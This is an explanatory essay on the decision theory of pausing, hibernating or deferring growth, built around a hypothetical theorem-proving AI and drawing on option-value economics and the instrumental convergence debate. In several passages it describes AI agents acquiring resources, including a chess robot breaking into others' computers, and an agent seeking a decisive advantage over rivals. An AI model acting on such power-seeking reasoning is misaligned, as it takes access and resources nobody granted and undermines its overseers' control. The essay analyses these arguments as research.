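# Whether a rational agent would pause its own growth and hibernate

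## What it means for an agent to pause, defer or hibernate

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. An agent is anything that has goals and chooses its acts to suit them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most textbook problems in the field are about which act is best. A less familiar question is whether the agent should act now or wait, and it matters most for agents that could wait a very long time. A computer program, for example, can stop, keep its memory and its machines, and resume decades later where it left off.

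A program whose goal is to prove important theorems might be choosing between doubling its computing power today and hibernating for a century, with its present machines in storage and an instruction to restart on a fixed date. Doubling should let it prove more theorems, but the program is not certain that it would still work properly after the expansion. It also has only a rough idea of what makes a theorem important, and computing may be far cheaper in a hundred years. If it waits, though, its machines may decay in storage, or a rival may take the spare capacity.

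### Weighing now against later

The usual way to compare the two options is by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If doubling has a 90% chance of a result worth 20 and a 10% chance of wrecking the program, an outcome worth 0, its expected utility is 18.

Hibernating is harder to evaluate because its value depends on what the agent does after it wakes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Tarsney describes the standard method, which represents the future as a tree that forks wherever the agent makes a choice or the outcome depends on chance. A policy (Tarsney calls it a "strategy") specifies an act for every fork where the agent chooses, and so fixes the probability of each final outcome. The agent values each branch by the best policy still available to it from that point.

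The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of an outcome for each period the outcome is delayed. If δ is 0.99 per year, a theorem proved next year is worth 99% as much as one proved today. The hazard, h, is the chance per period that the agent ceases to exist or loses its opportunity because it is waiting.

Researchers do not always separate discounting for delay from the risk of not surviving it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a single discount factor can represent both. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains why. If the agent faces a known and constant hazard rate λ, its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals a discount factor of e^(−λ) applied t times. An agent that included the same danger in both δ and h would count it twice. It is cleaner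 to use δ only for the value lost through delay itself, and h for the chance of not surviving the delay.

### Four ways of stopping

A pause is any deliberate delay of an act that the agent could take now. Pauses differ in whether the agent still learns about the world, still thinks, keeps its resources, and can resume.

In a growth pause, the agent stops gaining resources and capabilities but otherwise carries on. The theorem prover would leave the extra machines alone and keep working with the ones it has. In hibernation, the agent stops nearly all activity but keeps its goals and resources until a wake condition (a date or an event) is met. In deferral, it leaves a decision to someone else or waits for their approval. The program might ask its owner about the doubling and get on with other work. Permanent shutdown is not a pause, because the agent never resumes, although from the outside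 it may look the same as hibernation until the wake condition is met.

| | Still learns? | Still thinks? | Keeps its resources? | Can resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, whenever it chooses |
| Hibernation | Barely; it watches for the wake condition | Hardly | Yes | Yes, at the wake condition |
| Deferral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the other party decides |
| Permanent shutdown | No | No | No | No |

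A growth pause and a deferral differ only in who ends the wait. Hibernation differs from both in that the agent learns almost nothing while it sleeps. It therefore benefits from waiting only if the world improves without it, or if someone else leaves it what they have learned. An agent that wants to find things out, or to think harder about its own aims, needs to stay awake.

### The waiting formula

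Write A for the expected utility of acting now, and W for the expected utility of the best choice that will be available one period later. Waiting one period is then worth

**δ(1 − h)W**

and the agent should wait only if this is larger than A. The formula treats the case in which the agent loses out as worth zero. Anything it produces during the pause, such as theorems proved on the old machines, comes on top.

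Over n periods with the same δ and h, the multiplier becomes [δ(1 − h)]ⁿ, so small yearly rates compound. If the theorem prover discounts by 1% a year and faces a yearly hazard of 0.5%, the multiplier falls to about 0.22 over a century, and waking up has to be worth more than four and a half times as much as doubling today. With no discounting and a yearly hazard of 0.1%, the multiplier is about 0.90, and W needs to be only about 11% larger than A.

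*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that the same comparison applies to problems in several sciences, such as when an animal should mature and when an owner should extract a mineral. In each case, the rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates are equal. Taking logarithms puts the formula above in the same form. The agent waits if ln(W/A), the growth of the reward, exceeds −ln δ − ln(1 − h), which adds the effect of impatience to the effect of danger.

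How long the agent waits depends on how the reward grows. If it grows by a fixed amount each year and the discount rate is 5%, Tannira and Bettencourt find that the best time to collect is year 20. If it grows by a constant percentage that exceeds the discount rate, there is no best time to collect, and an agent that starts out waiting waits forever. This is awkward for hibernation, because an agent instructed only to stay asleep while sleeping looks better may never have a reason to wake.

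An agent's estimate of its chance of surviving a long wait also depends on how certain it is about the hazard. An agent certain that the hazard is 1.5% a year estimates about a 22% chance of surviving a century. If 1.5% is only the average of a wide spread of guesses, the chance can be much higher. It is 40% with the spread that produces the hyperbolic discount curve known from psychology. Most of the cases in which the agent survives that long are ones where the hazard is low, so uncertainty about the hazard makes a long wait look better than the average suggests.

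Suppose that δ is 1, h is 0, the doubling stays on offer on the same terms, and the agent will still choose by the same values. Then W is at least as large as A, because the agent can do later whatever it could have done today. Pausing can be worse than acting only if at least one of these conditions fails.

Reasons to wait affect different parts of the formula. New evidence raises W because it helps the agent choose better, and the expected gain is the value of information. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) models a choice between two rewards, one of uncertain value, and finds that delay is often best when the two are hard to tell apart at first and the agent loses little by observing further. Reflection can raise W without new evidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions an agent should expect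 to gain by working out its values in more detail before acting on them. Better conditions, such as cheaper computing, raise W even if the agent learns nothing. Another person's approval can also raise W if that person knows something the agent does not, but the agent then no longer decides how long to wait.

Other reasons to pause lower A. Growth that the agent cannot undo is worth less than it seems, because it gives up the option value of leaving the choice open. Building a successor, a more capable agent that the present one creates or turns itself into, can also be worth less than it seems. If the successor might pursue different goals, its extra power is worth less, judged by the present agent's goals, and may do harm. Rivals are a reason against waiting, because they raise h, since one of them may take the opportunity first, and lower W by leaving less to take.

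W also depends on a forecast that the agent will wake on time and then choose by its present values. An agent that can rewrite its own code cannot take this for granted.

### The case for growing

Most writers on artificial agents presume that they will try to grow. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. Omohundro's organisation, Self-Aware Systems, uses the example of a chess-playing robot that was never given the goal of acquiring computers. Once it learns about the internet, it still has a reason to break into other people's machines, because their computing power would help it play better.

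Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Things such as intelligence and resources would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with modest goals could have reason to do so. One that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. One that wanted 32 paperclips and has made them could spend further resources on checking the count. More recently, If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better by making yourself smarter.

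For the theorem prover, this is a good argument that doubling beats never doubling. But the prover is choosing between doubling now and doubling later, and W already includes the option of growing later. If computing power helps with almost any goal today, it will presumably do so in a century. The thesis therefore raises the value of both options without settling which is better. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) accept that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and still argue that an advanced civilisation might do best to sleep for aeons. However, their civilisations expand first, so their proposal doesn't support the prover's plan to sleep before it grows.

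Bostrom's argument about discounting leaves the same gap. He says that an agent that discounts the future may still keep expanding. Resources that arrive very late are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would use to fetch them, because it would use those very late too. This correctly shows that sending one more probe a hundred million years from now can be better than not sending it, but it doesn't show whether to send the first probe this century or the next.

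Arguments for growing at once need additional premises. Growth can compound, so machines acquired today help the agent acquire more tomorrow, and a year's delay loses a year's returns. Being first can also matter. Bostrom singles out an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an agent would value its own improvement very highly, and waiting would be very risky for it.

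Bostrom lists reasons why an agent with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. The technology may not be useful enough to justify the resources needed to develop it, or the agent may doubt its own stability and prefer not to create something that could threaten it. A very high discount rate would also discourage the investment. So although impatience, meaning a low δ, counts against waiting, it also lowers A whenever growth is an investment that pays off slowly.

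### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow disputes an earlier step in the argument, the inference that if something is useful to have, it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve most of their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take time they would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to enhance its own mind.

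Gallow investigates what rationality alone favours by imagining an agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement or acquiring resources. But Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires in many simple cases, and to prefer choices that allow more choices later.

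That last bias favours waiting. In a game called Take or Wait?, Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. She will probably wait on the first day, since taking the first prize is rational only if she likes it at least as much as every later one. If there are a hundred prizes and her desire for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in a hundred.

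The game strongly favours waiting, because Sia loses nothing by delaying and no prize disappears. Gallow describes a variant in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, the reasoning that made her wait for prizes makes her more likely to pull the trigger, so the bias is not a form of caution. The paper's evidence about growth is also limited, because none of its worked examples of multi-stage decisions lets Sia build up resources first and spend them later, which is the behaviour that worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

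Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes up the same distinction and adds that agents have several goals at once, so an agent may reject a means that serves one goal because it would set back the others. Even if agents do pursue power, how much they will pursue remains an open question.

Tarsney defends part of the older view. Power is a convergent goal in the decision-tree framework, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Doubling today and sleeping for a century may well be two such options, since doubling gives the agent more computing power and sleeping may leave open more uses for computing power. The ranking becomes more informative for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The case for growing at once is strongest if the agent has that chance now and a rival could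 remove it during the wait.

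## Waiting to learn about the world

If the theorem prover could find out in advance whether it would still work properly after doubling, it might avoid wrecking itself, which would be worth some delay. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent should never expect to lose by examining free evidence before it chooses, but the proof relies on conditions that many agents do not meet. An agent that sleeps through the wait will also miss much of what it wants to know.

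### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose an act a from a fixed set. The world is in one of several possible states s, to which the agent gives probabilities P(s), and U(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s. If the agent chooses now, it gets the expected utility of the best single act:

**maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)**

Alternatively, it can first observe one of several possible results e, revise its probabilities to P(s | e), and choose afterwards. Before it looks, this plan is worth

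**Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)**

Good's theorem is that the plan to look first is worth at least as much as choosing now. The difference is the value of information.

To prove this, let b be the act that is best now. Whichever result appears, b is still available, so the agent will choose something at least as good as b by its revised probabilities. The plan to look is therefore worth at least Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(b, s). Since P(e)P(s | e), summed over all the results, is P(s), this equals the expected utility of b today. Looking raises expected utility unless a single act would be best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that gives each American state the tax regime that suits it best. Total income can't be lower than under the best single national regime, because the government could still give every state that regime.

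In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives an example of a gambler to whom two horses seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −50 cents and the gambler should not bet. But the gambler can first listen to a free and accurate weather forecast. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. After hearing the forecast, the gambler bets on the horse the weather favours and expects to gain 25 cents.

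The theorem prover's doubling, worth 20 if it succeeds, had an expected utility of 18 because of the 10% risk of failure. Suppose that staying at its present size is worth 10, and that a test would reveal whether the doubling would fail. The prover could then double only if the doubling would succeed, which raises its expected utility by 1, to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19. If it discounts by 1% a year and faces a yearly hazard of 0.5%, it should wait at most about three and a half years for the result, ignoring whatever it produces in the meantime, so the test alone would not justify hibernating for a century.

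### When looking first can hurt

Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" information must cost no time or opportunity, as well as no money. Waiting is therefore free only if the agent loses nothing by delay and faces no hazard. Even then, waiting can go wrong. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a decision maker who can always get more free information and can postpone the decision for any finite time. A decision maker who always waits for the next piece never acts. Good's theorem supports each individual wait but not a policy of always waiting, because it assumes that the agent eventually chooses. One remedy is to set a time limit on the decision.

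Learning must also leave the options and the world unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether it is dry, he replies that it must be, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could look up who the villain is. Looking it up would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without knowing. If the only conclusive way for the theorem prover to test doubling is to double, it has the same problem as Costello.

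Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) describes an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It holds one of 100 lottery tickets and can choose either a sure $1,000 or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The gamble's average payoff is $1,090, but with the weighting used in the paper's main example, the agent values it at only about $990 and takes the sure $1,000. If the agent learned that its ticket was one of the first 11, it would value the gamble at about $1,650 and switch. On any other ticket the two options pay the same. Looking at the ticket first therefore amounts to taking the gamble, so the agent would rather not look.

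A similar problem can arise for an agent without precise probabilities. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers an agent that has a set of candidate probabilities and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. The agent can abstain and get 0, or bet that a signal, 0 or 1, matches a hidden digit. The bet wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. According to one candidate they always match, and according to another they never do. Without seeing the signal, the agent abstains and gets 0. If it has to let the signal decide whether it bets, its worst expected result is −1/2.

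Iskandar proves that information cannot have negative value for such an agent if it can commit to ignoring the signal. The ticket holder can likewise look safely if it commits to taking the $1,000 whatever it sees. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, accept that agents with imprecise beliefs may sometimes avoid free evidence, and prefer theories that permit this to theories that require it.

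### Trusting one's own judgement

An agent that meets all these conditions may still doubt that it will use the evidence well. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who thinks his captor will put a worm in his brain. He expects the worm to make him believe the opposite of every experimental result, so he has good reason not to look at any.

Neth shows that much milder doubts are enough. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and she may look at the first toss before deciding. If the first toss lands heads, the correct probability of another head is 2/3. A modest bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth 33 cents, and a very risky one that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. Without seeing the first toss, Ann can do no better than 0. If she thinks there is a chance ε that she will overreact to the first toss and take the very risky bet, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε to her,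 which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Her doubt is enough even if she would never in fact overreact.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that AI systems would have grounds for this kind of doubt. Exact updating is so hard to compute in general that real machines will at best approximate it, and their updating mechanisms could also malfunction. A hibernating agent probably has more reason to worry than most, because when it wakes it has to absorb a century of unfamiliar evidence at once, with nobody from its own time to check its conclusions.

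Looking can also leave an observer with poor eyesight worse off. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which an observer can place only to within one position. The observer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1. Without looking, the observer should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, an observer who looks learns only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so an observer who looks always loses 60 cents.

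The trap works only because the observer does not know exactly what evidence looking gave it. If it knew that its evidence was "52 to 54", it could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is disputed. Uncertain evidence is not in general a reason to avoid looking, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to one way of updating on such evidence.

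### When others react

The proof also assumes that the world does not respond to the agent's learning, but other agents often do. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can leave people worse off. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) finds the same problem in games where an informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. In one example, a receiver that has become too sure of some of the facts can no longer get any useful information from the sender.

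Someone who predicts that an agent will look can even react before it does. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its original estimate. It should therefore not look, even though the weather has no bearing on the money.

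Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. He showed that it fails for evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act would reveal about the world. Schwarz's agent follows causal decision theory, so the case counts against Skyrms's defence. Perfect prediction of people is far-fetched, but a program whose code others can read may be quite easy to predict.

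### What a sleeper can find out

An agent learns passively when evidence arrives without any effort on its part, such as when a star explodes, an exchange publishes a price, or other people report experimental results. Active learning requires the agent to do something, such as run a test or work through a calculation.

A hibernating agent can collect passive evidence after it wakes, but only if the evidence still exists. A published price will probably still be in an archive in a hundred years. The light of an exploding star fades within months or years, so the agent will miss it unless somebody records it. Active evidence does not exist until somebody produces it. The prover can't learn from an archive how its own code behaves on twice the hardware unless someone else has tried it.

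The future price of computing is the only one of the prover's uncertainties that it can expect to resolve by sleeping. Working out what makes a theorem important is value refinement, which takes thought.

Thinking, like observation, can be worth waiting for. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases in which the agent receives no new data and simply thinks. The main requirement is that the agent regards its future opinions as properly informed. Its current probability for a claim, given that it will end up 80% sure of that claim, should be 80%. Ulysses does not meet this requirement before he hears the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe and rightly distrusts that future belief. If an agent does meet the requirement, thinking before acting cannot lower its expected utility, leaving aside the resources used for computing.

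### Going closer to see better

In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva model an agent that stays awake while it waits. The agent moves along a line with a reward at each end. It knows the value of one reward and has to estimate the value of the other from noisy observations that arrive at fixed times. It incurs a penalty for elapsed time and for the effort of moving, and the process ends when it collects a reward.

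They solve the problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end. After the last observation there is nothing more to learn, so the best move depends only on the agent's position and its current estimate. They then go back to the previous observation, average over the estimates that the last one might produce, and find the best move there. Repeating this back to the start gives a best move for every combination of time, position, estimate and confidence in the estimate.

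The agent's best move depends on its confidence in its estimate as well as on the estimate itself. In one example, the known reward is worth 1, and the second observation leaves the estimate of the uncertain reward unchanged at 1.10. The best move still changes because the agent is now more confident in the estimate, though it continues to hold off. If the second observation instead raises the estimate to 1.90, the agent takes the uncertain reward without waiting for the third observation.

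Even when the rewards look alike, which is when delay pays best, each observation is worth less than the one before. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then after j observations one more can raise the expected reward by at most

**σ / √(2πj(j + 1))**

Wang and colleagues use this to calculate in advance when further observations become useless, which in their worked example is after the eighth. This rules out the endless postponement that Skyrms described, but only under certain conditions. One is that the agent loses more by waiting for an observation than by going to collect the chosen reward. Hibernation is attractive mainly when the agent loses very little by waiting, and then their result sets no limit.

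The agent may also do better to approach a reward that it doesn't currently prefer. Suppose that observations become more accurate closer to the uncertain reward, and the first observation suggests that this reward is slightly worse than the known one. If observations were equally accurate everywhere, the agent would start moving towards the known reward. Instead, it moves towards the uncertain one to observe it more accurately. The next observation shows that the uncertain reward is slightly better, and the agent is well placed to take it. If it had moved towards the known reward, the difference would have been too small to justify turning back.

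The theorem prover could do something similar without growing. It could shut down half its machines, run on the rest for a while, and switch the others back on. That would show how its code handles a doubling in machines, though a larger system might develop faults that a smaller one doesn't have. If growth were easy to undo, a trial expansion would be even more informative.

### Staying awake, or leaving a sentry

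An agent that pauses its growth but stays awake can get all the evidence a hibernating agent can. It can also observe events that leave no record, run experiments, and think. As long as Good's conditions hold, this extra evidence cannot lower the agent's expected utility, so the only argument for sleeping is that staying awake uses energy and wears out the agent's machines. If the test of doubling would raise the prover's expected utility by 1 and staying awake long enough to run it would lower that utility by 0.2, the prover should stay awake, run the test, and then reconsider.

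Hibernation can be the better choice when an agent can learn little more except by waiting for the world to change, or when staying active uses a lot of resources. It can also be better when Good's conditions fail, for example when the agent expects to misread what it sees or to provoke others by watching them.

Hibernation with a sentry falls between the two. The sentry is a small process that stays awake while the rest of the agent sleeps. At a minimum, it has to watch for the wake condition and keep a clock, so that the agent wakes by some final date even if the condition is never met. It should also record short-lived events that the agent will want to know about later. It should store the raw readings rather than its own conclusions, because a simple process is likely to update badly, and the agent can interpret the readings when it wakes. Exact records would also help with the problem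 of the unmarked clock, because an agent that knows its instrument read 53, and how often the instrument is wrong, knows exactly what its evidence is.

The sentry also needs a rule for doubtful signals. If c is the loss from waking the agent and L is the loss from sleeping through a real event, the sentry should wake the agent whenever the probability that the event is real exceeds c/L. If c is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2%. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 alarms will be false, but the sentry should not learn to ignore them.

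A simple sentry cannot notice that something the agent never thought of has become important. Suppose the prover goes to sleep with instructions to watch the price of computing, and mathematicians then discover a method that makes its planned expansion pointless. The sentry won't respond to the discovery, because it watches only the price. The agent could wake briefly every few years to read what others have published, or it could give the sentry enough understanding to judge what matters. Such a sentry would use more computing power, and the arrangement would start to resemble a growth pause.

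## Irreversible growth and how long to wait

Evidence is useful only while an agent can still act on it. If the theorem prover doubles its machines and then finds that the extra capacity was a waste, the discovery helps little unless the prover can recover what it spent. The irreversibility of growth is therefore a separate reason to wait. Economists have worked out how strong this reason is, mostly by studying dams, factories and oil fields.

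### The irreversibility effect

Suppose that an expansion costs 100, none of which can be recovered, and will prove to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chances. Its expected value is 110, so expanding now has an expected net gain of 10. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth doing if its expected benefits exceed its costs, so the agent should expand.

But suppose the agent will find out which value is correct if it waits one period. It can then expand if the answer is 150, for a gain of 50, and do nothing if the answer is 70. With δ = 0.9, waiting is worth

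**0.9 × (½ × 50 + ½ × 0) = 22.5**

which is more than twice as much as expanding now. Delay alone doesn't achieve this. If the agent learned nothing in the meantime, it would face the same gamble one period later, and waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* about wild land, which a society can develop later but cannot restore. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year and coined the term "irreversibility effect" for how the prospect of learning more makes an agent less willing to do what it cannot undo. The effect can occur even if the agent is not averse to risk, but according to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

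In the example, the agent gives up a tenth of its gain by waiting if the expansion is good, an expected loss of 2.5. It avoids losing 30 if the expansion is bad, an expected saving of 15. The possible loss therefore affects the decision much more than the possible gain. Expanding at once would be better only if the good outcome were worth more than 400, instead of 150. But if the agent could reverse a bad expansion and lose less than 5, it should expand at once.

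In the waiting formula, W is 25 and A is 10. With δ at 0.9, waiting is better unless the hazard is above about 56% per period.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example in which waiting also means losing a year's income. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. Pindyck treats the $386 as part of the cost of building, because building uses up the chance to wait. The full cost is then $1,186, more than the factory's value of $1,100, so the firm should wait. It should build now if it had no option to build later, or if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost year of sales would then matter more than the risk of a low price.

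Environmental economists and investment theorists measure the benefit of waiting differently. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examined how the two measures relate, after Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) gives the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value that learning adds for an agent that waits, which is 22.5 − 9 = 13.5 in the first example. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net advantage of waiting over acting, 22.5 − 10 = 12.5. The difference of 1 is what an agent that learned nothing would lose by waiting one period.

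### Waiting until the value is twice the cost

An agent rarely learns everything in one period. The value of growing usually keeps changing, so the agent has to decide how good the opportunity must look before it stops waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) solves a simple version of this problem. One of its examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but a government that decides not to build it this year can still build it next year.

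In their model, an expansion has a fixed cost I and a value V that follows a random walk in percentage terms. The agent always knows V's current value but not its future values, and the option to expand never expires. The best policy is to wait until V reaches a threshold V* and then expand.

Raising the threshold increases the eventual gain, V* − I. It also means that the agent gets the gain later, and perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel show that these two disadvantages together multiply the gain by (V/V*)^β, where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on the agent's circumstances. The policy is therefore worth

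**(V* − I)(V/V*)^β**

today. Setting the derivative with respect to V* equal to zero gives V* = β(V* − I), and therefore

**V* = β/(β − 1) × I**

Dixit and Pindyck use the same rule. To find β, one needs the interest rate r, the payout rate y and the volatility σ. It is the positive solution of

**½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − y)β − r = 0**

In Pindyck's main example, r and y are both 4% and σ is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. The middle term disappears because r equals y. This leaves 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, or β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and β/(β − 1) is also 2. The agent should therefore wait until the expansion is worth twice its cost.

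If the expansion costs 100 and is worth exactly 100 today, expanding now gains nothing. Waiting until its value reaches 200 is worth (200 − 100) × (100/200)² = 25, while waiting for 150 or 300 is worth about 22. McDonald and Siegel (1986), the published version of the paper, also finds that at reasonable parameter values it is best to wait until the value is twice the cost, in this case for investors who are risk-averse but hold diversified portfolios.

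The payout rate is the share of V that the expansion would produce each year once running. For the theorem prover, it represents the theorems that the extra machines would prove. An agent that waits goes without those theorems, so a higher payout rate lowers the threshold. If the payout rate were zero, the agent would lose nothing by waiting and would never expand, however valuable the expansion became.

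Volatility is the typical size of the yearly change in V. It raises the threshold because the agent can take advantage of a rise in V and ignore a fall. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for the right to drill while spending less on drilling. Oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict.

Raising the interest rate, at which the agent discounts later costs and benefits, can move the threshold in either direction. If the payout rate stays the same, a higher interest rate makes delaying the cost more attractive, so the threshold rises. McDonald and Siegel instead keep the expected growth of V the same, so the payout rate rises too and the threshold falls.

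They also find that a constant risk of V suddenly dropping to zero, the hazard h, affects the rule in the same way as a higher discount rate.

| Change from the base case | β | Expand when V reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 times the cost |
| Volatility of 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 times |
| Volatility of 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 times |
| Payout rate of 2% | 1.41 | 3.41 times |
| Payout rate of 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 times |
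| Interest rate of 8%, same payout rate | 1.56 | 2.78 times |
| 4% yearly risk of losing the opportunity | 2.56 | 1.64 times |

For the theorem prover, with its 1% discount rate and 0.5% hazard, β is about 1.5 if the value of doubling has a volatility of 20% and no tendency to rise or fall. The prover should then wait until doubling is worth about three times its cost. This threshold is higher for patient agents that face little danger.

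The rule sets a precise condition for a hibernating agent to wake, but that condition may never be met. In the base case, an expansion worth 100 today has only an even chance of ever being worth 200. The policy is still the best one available at the start, even though in some futures the expansion reaches 190 and the agent never wakes.

The rule also assumes that volatility never declines. That may be reasonable for the price of computing, which can always change again, but not for a fixed fact, such as whether the prover's code would work on twice the hardware. As the prover learns about a fixed fact, it has less left to learn by waiting, so the threshold should fall towards the cost. An agent that applied the rule to this kind of uncertainty would wait too long.

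### When learning makes an agent less cautious

The irreversibility effect does not hold for every irreversible choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asks whether an agent that will learn more before its next decision keeps more options open now than one that starts out equally uncertain but will learn less.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, an agent that would wait for a little information would also wait for more. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, better information cannot lower the value of leaving the choice open, and it doesn't change the value of committing now. Epstein gets the same result for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. The more the planner will learn about the future value of farmland and highways, the less land it paves at first.

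Saving is different, because the prospect of learning more can either lower or raise spending today. Suppose an agent spreads its wealth over three periods and will learn something about the return on its savings before the second. This gives it a reason to spend less in the first period, because whatever it spends then is gone, while extra savings would let it take advantage of good news. But learning also improves the agent's overall prospects, so it can afford to spend more in the first period.

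Which effect is stronger depends on the agent's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the agent consumes more. The prospect of learning makes the agent save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, saving doesn't change.

Expecting to learn the return on savings can have little effect on how much an agent saves. Suppose savings keep their value until the second period and are then multiplied by either 1 or 4, with equal chances, and the agent does not discount. An agent with a relative risk aversion of 2 saves 64.2% of its wealth in the first period if it will not learn the multiplier before choosing how much to save in the second, and 63.9% if it will. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, it saves 76.5% and 76.9%, respectively.

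In Epstein's last example, which is about growth, a firm orders machines now and hires workers later, when it has a better forecast of its product's price. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of a more accurate forecast leads the firm to order fewer machines, as the irreversibility effect suggests. If they can't, the firm may order more, because the number of machines it has will limit how much it can expand production if the forecast price is high.

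When the effect holds, committing now only removes later options. In the saving and machinery examples, the present choice also affects how much the agent can gain from its later options. Epstein's objection does not apply to the prover if its only choice is whether to double. If the prover can buy any number of machines, and having more would help it use what it learns, the prospect of learning could be a reason to buy more now.

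In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) later found that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It still fails if the agent is very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This fits Epstein's saver, who saves less when relative risk aversion is high. In Epstein's model, the same parameter measures both risk aversion and this reluctance.

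### Small steps and new options

Growth can also give an agent new options. More machines let the prover attempt problems it could not attempt before. In the example with values of 150 and 70, suppose expanding now would also open up other opportunities that will be gone one period later. If those opportunities are worth more than 12.5, the agent should expand now.

Using the capacity may be optional too. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986) values capacity one unit at a time and gives each unit its own option value. Pindyck explains the idea with a plant that can stop production when the price is low and restart when it recovers. Its owner has paid for the plant but does not have to run it at a loss. Likewise, if the prover could switch off its new machines, it would lose no more than the price of the machines if the expansion disappointed. This would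 not protect it against a fault that damaged the part of the program that switches them off.

The agent has even less reason to pause if it can learn what growth is worth only by growing. Waiting is then worth 9 and expanding is worth 10, so the agent should expand immediately.

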